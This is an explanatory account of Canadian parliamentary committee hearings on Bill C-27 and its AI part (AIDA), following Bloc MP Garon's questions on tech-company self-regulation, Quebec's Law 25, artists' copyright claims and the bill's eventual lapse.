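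He also asked about a federal registry of large models and whether the companies found it too complex. Foster said the problem was that it would not work, because a model's safety depends on how a customer uses it, and the only way to learn how it performs is to test it for that use with that customer's data. This is a better reason not to treat registration as proof of safety than to have no registry. Hadfield had proposed a registry to give the government basic information about who was building large models and what the risks were. Bengio was worried about abilities that are dangerous regardless of the customer, such as helping with cyberattacks.

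Garon asked Rachel Curran of Meta about the ranking of online content, which the minister's amendments would have made a high-impact use. He asked whether Meta chose what people saw. "Yes, it does," she said, and explained that its systems pick up signals about users' interests. She feared that under AIDA, government regulators would make that choice instead.

When Garon asked whether a voluntary approach could succeed, Curran said that self-regulation was not the right approach. She wanted Parliament to define disinformation and other unacceptable content in a separate online harms bill, after an open debate, and said that Meta would enforce the rules. He asked whether it was contradictory to oppose content rules in one bill and welcome them in another that would lead to the same outcome. Curran replied that speech rules were constitutionally sensitive and that putting them in an AI bill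 would bring them in "through the back door".

Her position was not really contradictory, since a law about what people may say deserves a debate on that subject, even if the result is similar. But her position depended on a separate bill. The government introduced one, Bill C-63, later that month. It covered content such as incitement to hatred and the sexual exploitation of children, but not disinformation in general, and Parliament never passed it.

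In the second round Garon asked Curran whether a company that adopted higher ethical standards than its competitors would lose market share, profits or customers. This was the free-rider problem again, from the point of view of the company that behaves well. Curran saw no disadvantage, since Meta wanted people to trust its brand. If that were generally true, companies would have good commercial reasons to regulate themselves, and it would be harder to see why she had just rejected self-regulation. Reputation probably does work where customers can see what a company does, such as when they notice a fake video, but they can't see that a company skipped a safety test.

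Garon then asked Craig where disinformation and electoral interference fitted among risks to health, human rights and safety, adding that he was no expert and was unsure what he thought of that definition. He seems to have confused the bill's list with Microsoft's internal categories, which Craig had described earlier. She answered that disinformation could count as psychological harm or as an effect on human rights. Foster used the question to argue that a single law for all AI was too broad, and that Health Canada or the financial regulator should handle their own fields. Curran said that members could simply add election disinformation to AIDA as a specific use, which is hard to reconcile with her earlier argument for keeping content rules out of it.

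In his last turn, Garon said he was "a little confused". The companies had told the committee that AI needed regulation and, for the most part, that Canada should move quickly, but they had also found fault with the bill and suggested changing other laws instead. He listed the ones he had noted, including the Criminal Code and the laws on elections, copyright, patents and health. He said that changing them all would mean endless work, especially in a minority Parliament, and would end with no regulation at all. He then asked whether all this was "a rather clever way" of saying that the companies wanted no rules.

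Foster denied it and said that existing laws could offer a faster route. Garon doubted that Health Canada or the chief electoral officer had the expertise to act before the next election, and said that Health Canada sometimes had trouble regulating medication. Foster thought they could act sooner than the government could pass C-27, write its regulations and train new staff. Garon asked each company for a written list of every statute it wanted changed. Foster replied that such a list would be "a significant undertaking" and that some statutes might need no change, because regulators could already apply them to AI. The chair left the companies free to send what they thought relevant, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 109* (2024).

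Garon's suspicion fits some witnesses better than others. Foster had called regulating all AI in one law "a bit of a fool's errand" and doubted that the bill would much change Amazon's approach to responsible AI. Curran had said that passing something was a good idea and that the original AIDA was "a pretty good bill". Still, Garon's request for a list was sensible, because without one the committee could not compare the companies' alternative with the bill it was studying.

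The companies' answers to the Liberal Ryan Turnbull supported Garon's doubts about voluntary rules more than any answer Garon got himself. Turnbull asked which of the four companies had adopted the Canadian government's voluntary code for advanced generative AI, and none said it had. Foster pointed to commitments made at the White House, while Google and Microsoft were concentrating on a G7 code. Curran said Meta had asked to join the Canadian code and learned that it was only for Canadian companies.

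## Questions on Quebec's powers and culture in the Bill C-27 study

The Bloc initially supported Bill C-27. On 28 November 2022 Sébastien Lemire, whom Garon later replaced on the industry committee, told the House that such a bill was urgently needed. He had met the minister that January, while the government was still preparing the bill, and had insisted on the primacy of Quebec's own privacy law. According to openparliament.ca, he thanked the minister for listening and warned that Europe was threatening to withdraw its confidence in Canadian AI systems, particularly in banking. The bill then passed second reading by 205 to 109, with the Bloc in favour and the Conservatives opposed, according to the same site.

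At hearings on Bill C-27 on 12 and 14 February 2024, Garon questioned whether Ottawa was leaving Quebec enough of a say over AI and whether the bill did anything for a minority culture.

### Law 25 beside the federal bill

Quebec passed its privacy statute, Law 25, in September 2021, and most of it took effect two years later. It requires companies to assess privacy risks before they build a new system for handling personal information or send such information outside the province.

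Law 25 also requires a company to tell a person when it has made a decision about them entirely by automated processing, such as a loan refusal that no employee looked at. If the person asks, the company must say what personal information it used and give the main reasons and factors behind the decision. The person can have wrong information corrected and must get a chance to put their case to an employee who can review the decision.

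Bill C-27's privacy part also required companies to explain, on request, automated decisions that had a significant impact. Unlike Law 25, it covered systems that only helped a person decide, but it gave people no right to put their case to a human. Its maximum fine was 5% of worldwide revenue, against 4% in Quebec. So Law 25 was not stricter on every point, though several witnesses spoke as if it were.

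Quebec's and the federal privacy laws would have applied side by side. The federal cabinet can exempt companies from the federal rules for what they do inside a province whose own law is "substantially similar". Quebec has had this exemption since 2003, and Bill C-27 kept the cabinet's power to grant it. Banks, airlines and phone companies would still have come under the federal law, as would transfers of data across provincial borders. The government told the committee in writing that it expected Quebec's laws to take precedence through the exemption. François Joli-Coeur, a privacy lawyer, thought Quebec would meet the "substantially similar" test despite some discrepancies, according to openparliament.ca.

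AIDA, the AI part of the bill, had no such exemption. David Fraser, another lawyer, told the committee that AIDA applied to AI in connection with interprovincial activities, according to openparliament.ca. Most commercial AI products eventually cross a provincial border, so the primacy that Lemire had welcomed was much weaker for AI than for privacy.

### 12 February: who may train on a Quebec novel?

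The witnesses on 12 February came from the arts. Almost all of them wanted AI companies to get consent before using a work, keep records of what they used, and make those records public. They disagreed a little about the details:

| Witness | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Eleanor Noble and Marie Kelly, ACTRA (30,000 performers) | Consent for the use of a performer's name, image and likeness; damage to reputation to count as harm |
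| Stéphanie Hénault, Association nationale des éditeurs de livres (French-language publishers) | Procedures to respect copyright in training; disclosure of the content used; licence terms that bind users to copyright |
| Marie-Julie Desrochers, Coalition for the Diversity of Cultural Expressions | A detailed public summary of the copyrighted works used in training |
| Dave Forget and Samuel Bischoff, Directors Guild of Canada | Permission before any use, wherever in the world the training takes place |
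| Patrick Rogers, Music Canada | Training records open to rights holders; labels on AI-generated images; action on deepfakes |

The Liberal Ryan Turnbull objected that Bill C-27 did not deal with copyright and that the government was already consulting on it separately. Desrochers replied that the Copyright Act already prohibited unauthorized use, but that artists could not enforce it without knowing which works the companies had used. It seems right that a disclosure rule in AIDA would therefore let them enforce the existing law. Rogers answered the complaint that such records would be too hard to keep by saying that if AI could cure diseases and design cities, it could surely "generate a spreadsheet or write a bibliography".

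Garon first told the witnesses that he had prepared his questions with a "natural intelligence algorithm". He then asked Desrochers whether the issue was really money. He said an author can refuse to let a producer film a novel, and asked why AI companies could use works for free, without consent and without anyone knowing. Desrochers replied that the companies were not allowed to do this, and that the artists were asking Parliament not to create an exception that would let them.

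He asked where such exceptions existed. Desrochers named the European Union, where companies may mine texts and data unless the rights holder opts out. She had heard creators there say they spent hours withdrawing their consent from one website after another. Canadian witnesses often cited European law as the model for Bill C-27, but on this point the artists wanted Canada to do the opposite.

Garon next imagined that he had written a novel and wanted to know whether an AI company had copied it. Hénault said it would be very difficult to find out. Playing devil's advocate, Garon then asked why a machine that creates should be treated any differently from a novelist, who may have read 10,000 books and owes their authors nothing for the inspiration.

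Hénault replied that a machine is not a creator, which more or less assumes the answer. Her argument about licensing was better. Someone who buys a book has permission to read it, while companies that want to use books in other ways negotiate licences, and a market in licences for AI was already developing. Unlike reading, training also normally involves copying the text, and copyright law controls copying. No Canadian court had yet decided whether copying for this purpose broke the law, so Desrochers and Hénault were more confident than the state of the law justified.

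In his second turn, Garon asked about culture as a whole rather than individual works. The big technology companies had defined high-impact systems by their risks to people's health, safety and integrity. He asked whether the definition should include cultural diversity, and how that would work in practice. Desrochers said it should, but on the practical question she said only that people needed to think about indicators. That is a serious gap, because a company cannot assess its effect on cultural diversity without a way to measure it.

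Garon then raised the possibility, awkward for the artists, that overprotection could help Quebec culture disappear from global culture. He reasoned that if Canada protected its works much more than other countries did, AI companies would have less Canadian material to train on.

Desrochers answered that Quebec works would be a tiny minority of the training data even if the companies used all of them. She said that AI reproduces existing patterns of domination, so artists should not give up their works cheaply in the hope of better representation. The transcript, House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 110* (2024), shows no follow-up from Garon, whose time had run out. Her answer is persuasive about Quebec's share of the data, but a system may still handle Quebec French and history noticeably better with a few thousand more books. Licensing could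 provide those books with artists' consent, if AI companies find such a small market worth negotiating in.

### 14 February: "regulating modernity"

Two days later Garon questioned Jim Balsillie, founder of the Centre for Digital Rights and former co-chief executive of the company that made the BlackBerry phone. Balsillie wanted Parliament to take AIDA out of the bill and start again with a proper public consultation. He dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as "gaslighting" that distracted people from present harms.

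Garon first asked what difference more consultation would make to the government's ability to regulate such a new technology. Balsillie answered mostly with principles, saying that a law made without involving everyone it affected lacked democratic legitimacy and that Parliament should first settle basic rights, including rights to privacy, dignity and freedom from manipulation.

Garon's main point was that cultures around the world were becoming more alike, which was an issue for Quebec, yet Ottawa was treating AI as a purely regulatory and technological matter, "as if the federal government alone were responsible for regulating modernity". He asked what role Quebec and the other provinces should play, and whether Ottawa should consult and involve Quebec more.

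Balsillie agreed and went further, saying Bill C-27 would hurt Quebec "the most by far" because Quebec had set a higher bar with Law 25. He said it was unclear which law would prevail, but he expected the federal one to, and then "corporations are going to arbitrage away from Quebec". He compared this to a polluter moving to the side of a river with weaker pollution laws. He said the bill should spell out a strong role for the provinces, but that Quebec's best protection was to raise the federal standard to at least the level of Law 25. Garon replied, "We must avoid a race to the bottom."

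Under this argument, a company might spend $3 million a year complying with Quebec's rules but only $1 million in a province with weaker ones. If moving costs $4 million, the company recovers that in two years. Quebec loses the jobs and the taxes, so its government comes under pressure to weaken the law. Other provinces may then weaken theirs to stay ahead, and all of them end up with less protection than any of them wanted.

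This depends on the company escaping the strict law when it moves. A factory can escape strict pollution rules by moving because they apply where it stands, but privacy rules depend much more on whose information a company handles. A firm that moves from Gatineau to Ottawa but keeps serving Quebecers will still have to deal with Quebec's regulator, so it saves far less than $2 million a year.

Blaming the bill is also a problem because Ontario has no general privacy law for businesses, so the older and weaker federal law already applied there. Bill C-27 would have raised that standard and narrowed the gap with Quebec. Balsillie's prediction makes more sense if the federal law would have displaced Law 25, but the exemption made that unlikely for ordinary business within Quebec. The exemption depends on a federal cabinet order, which gives Quebec a good reason to want its place written into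 the law. The risk of displacing Quebec's rules was greater with AIDA, though Canadian courts usually let federal and provincial rules stand together when a company can obey both.

Other witnesses also wanted strong national rules. Catherine Régis had told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 5 February that Canada needed binding national requirements, partly for its credibility abroad. At the same hearing, Elissa Strome, who ran the national AI strategy at the research organization CIFAR, said that regulation would give companies stability and help their products work under other countries' rules. A single set of rules is also cheaper to follow than ten separate ones, especially for small companies.

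Régis saw a role for the provinces too, and Quebec was considering its own rules. In early 2024 the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, which advises the provincial government, published *Prêt pour l'IA* ("Ready for AI"), a report recommending a provincial framework law on AI. Balsillie's remedy, a high federal minimum, would remove most of the gain from moving within Canada while letting Quebec go further. However, companies could still face different rules in different provinces, and the remedy wouldn't address companies leaving for the United States.

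Garon was more sceptical about Balsillie's proposed right to contest the use of AI. He asked what individual has the money and technical knowledge to challenge one of these models. Balsillie said that civil society groups could bring cases, and that nobody could without a legal right. Another witness, the technology policy researcher Christelle Tessono, later gave Garon's doubt some support. She had contested a use of her data while working at Princeton and found it financially, emotionally and physically exhausting, even with her expertise.

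Garon's last question to Balsillie repeated one he had put to Desrochers, about systems that threaten minority cultures. Balsillie liked the idea of making culture a fundamental right and said that Quebec otherwise risked "homogenization and steamroll". But judges would find it hard to decide, for example, how few French songs a music service could recommend without violating that right. Desrochers had not solved this problem. On 5 February, Ignacio Cofone had proposed a more modest change, adding harms to groups and communities to AIDA's definition of harm, which covered only harm to individuals. This would at least have given Garon's concern a place in the bill.

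In a short second turn, Garon asked Tessono for a concrete example of bias in an app that people use every day. He said it was not a trick question and that he was really struggling to find one. She had already cited six Black people who lost refugee status after facial recognition misidentified them. Her everyday example was social media feeds that show children harmful content, which is a real problem but not an example of racial bias (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence, Number 111*, 2024).

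### Clause by clause

The committee began working through the bill in April 2024. It adopted its first amendment by 6 votes to 5, and the chair congratulated members on finishing "the first of 156 amendments on clause 2", according to openparliament.ca.

On 15 April the members debated when a company could call data anonymous and so avoid the privacy rules. Garon had asked Nicolas Papernot about this in January. The bill required "generally accepted best practices", and the NDP wanted to delete those words. Turnbull argued that keeping them would align the bill with Quebec's law (openparliament.ca, 2024).

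Garon called that "absolutely false". He said Quebec's law mentions best practices but also requires companies to follow criteria that the Quebec government sets by regulation. He feared that without these criteria the industry would write its own standards, and noted that the Canadian Anonymization Network, which had come up in the debate, was a lobby group of companies. Runa Angus, a department official, then read out the Quebec provision, which requires both. Her colleague Mark Schaan confirmed that the missing regulation was the only element that would not align, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #118 for Industry, Science and Technology*. Garon was right about the text, although Quebec's own regulation did not take effect until 30 May.

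Turnbull offered a compromise under which companies would have to follow both best practices and any federal regulations. Garon saw a possible loophole and asked whether the government could choose not to regulate, or could table "a regulation with no content". According to openparliament.ca, he also complained that the officials were giving the committee a "sales pitch" instead of answering questions about Quebec's law. The complaint was a bit harsh on Angus and Schaan, whose answers had supported his reading.

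Garon then tried to shape the bill's definition of "sensitive" personal information, which companies would need express consent to use. A Conservative amendment proposed a list. On 1 May Garon defended a Bloc addition, which his colleague Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay had moved in his absence. It would cover any other information that people could reasonably expect to keep private in its context. Schaan warned that too broad a list would overwhelm people with consent requests. He cited a Supreme Court ruling that the sensitivity of financial information depends on the context (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 121* (2024)).

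The Wire Report's *INDU committee stuck on amendments to 'sensitive data' in Digital Charter Act* (2024) noted that the committee was still stuck on the definition on 6 May. Garon withdrew the Bloc's text and proposed a new one. It opened with a general test, a "high expectation of privacy", which resembles the one in Quebec's law. It then listed examples, including ethnic origin, political and union membership, health, genetic and biometric data, passwords and financial data. He particularly stressed biometric data, because people can't change their fingerprints after a theft.

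Garon said that European law had inspired the list and that European banks still worked perfectly well, which he had checked with French friends. The EU's list of specially protected data covers most of his examples but leaves out financial information, the one in dispute, so the health of European banks is little evidence of what would happen if Canada included it. He added that Ottawa's separate plans for open banking, which lets customers share their account data between institutions, must not impose federal rules on Desjardins, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #122 for Industry, Science and Technology* (2024).

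### How the bill ended

The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 136* (2024) shows that by September the committee was still on clause 2 and had reached only the ninth Conservative amendment. It was stuck on the proposed privacy tribunal. The Conservatives and the NDP thought the tribunal would weaken the Privacy Commissioner, but the government would not drop it. On 26 September Brian Masse of the NDP said the committee could probably no longer get to the AI part of the bill.

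Near the end of that day's meeting, the members discussed Minister Champagne's comments to reporters the day before, when he had accused the opposition of slowing the bill for over a year. The Conservatives wanted a formal motion in response. Garon blamed the minister for meddling publicly in the committee's work, but he proposed dropping the motion and sending a letter urging Champagne to be more careful. Everyone agreed, and the chair thanked Garon for getting the committee out of "this impasse" (openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #136 for Industry, Science and Technology*), though the members were still deadlocked over the tribunal.

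On 10 December Masse asked the House to let the committee split the bill and save the privacy part. Lemire, who had welcomed the bill two years earlier, said it had been outdated as soon as the government introduced it, because ChatGPT appeared right afterwards. René Villemure, another Bloc member, said the bill's reliance on industry self-regulation was like asking a fox to guard the henhouse. Time ran out before a vote, as openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #386 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2024) shows. The bill was still in committee when the session ended on 6 January 2025, the date given in the House of Commons' *Votes*. The committee never reached AIDA, so its members never voted on whether a threat to a minority culture should count as a harm.

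At the finance committee in September 2025, Garon argued with Turnbull and was still complaining about the fruitless months spent on Bill C-27. By then Canada had its first minister of artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon, who launched a national strategy, "AI for All," on 4 June 2026. The government followed it with a bill restricting social media access for children under 16 and, on 15 June, a new privacy bill.

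Solomon told the industry committee that the privacy bill would let people have deepfakes of themselves deleted and would create a regulator with real power over offenders, according to the Comité permanent de l'industrie et de la technologie's *Témoignages, Numéro 045* (2026). He described no general duties like those in AIDA for the makers of high-impact systems, but the bill would require more transparency when a computer decides on someone's mortgage or job. Quebecers have had rights concerning such automated decisions under Law 25 since 2023.
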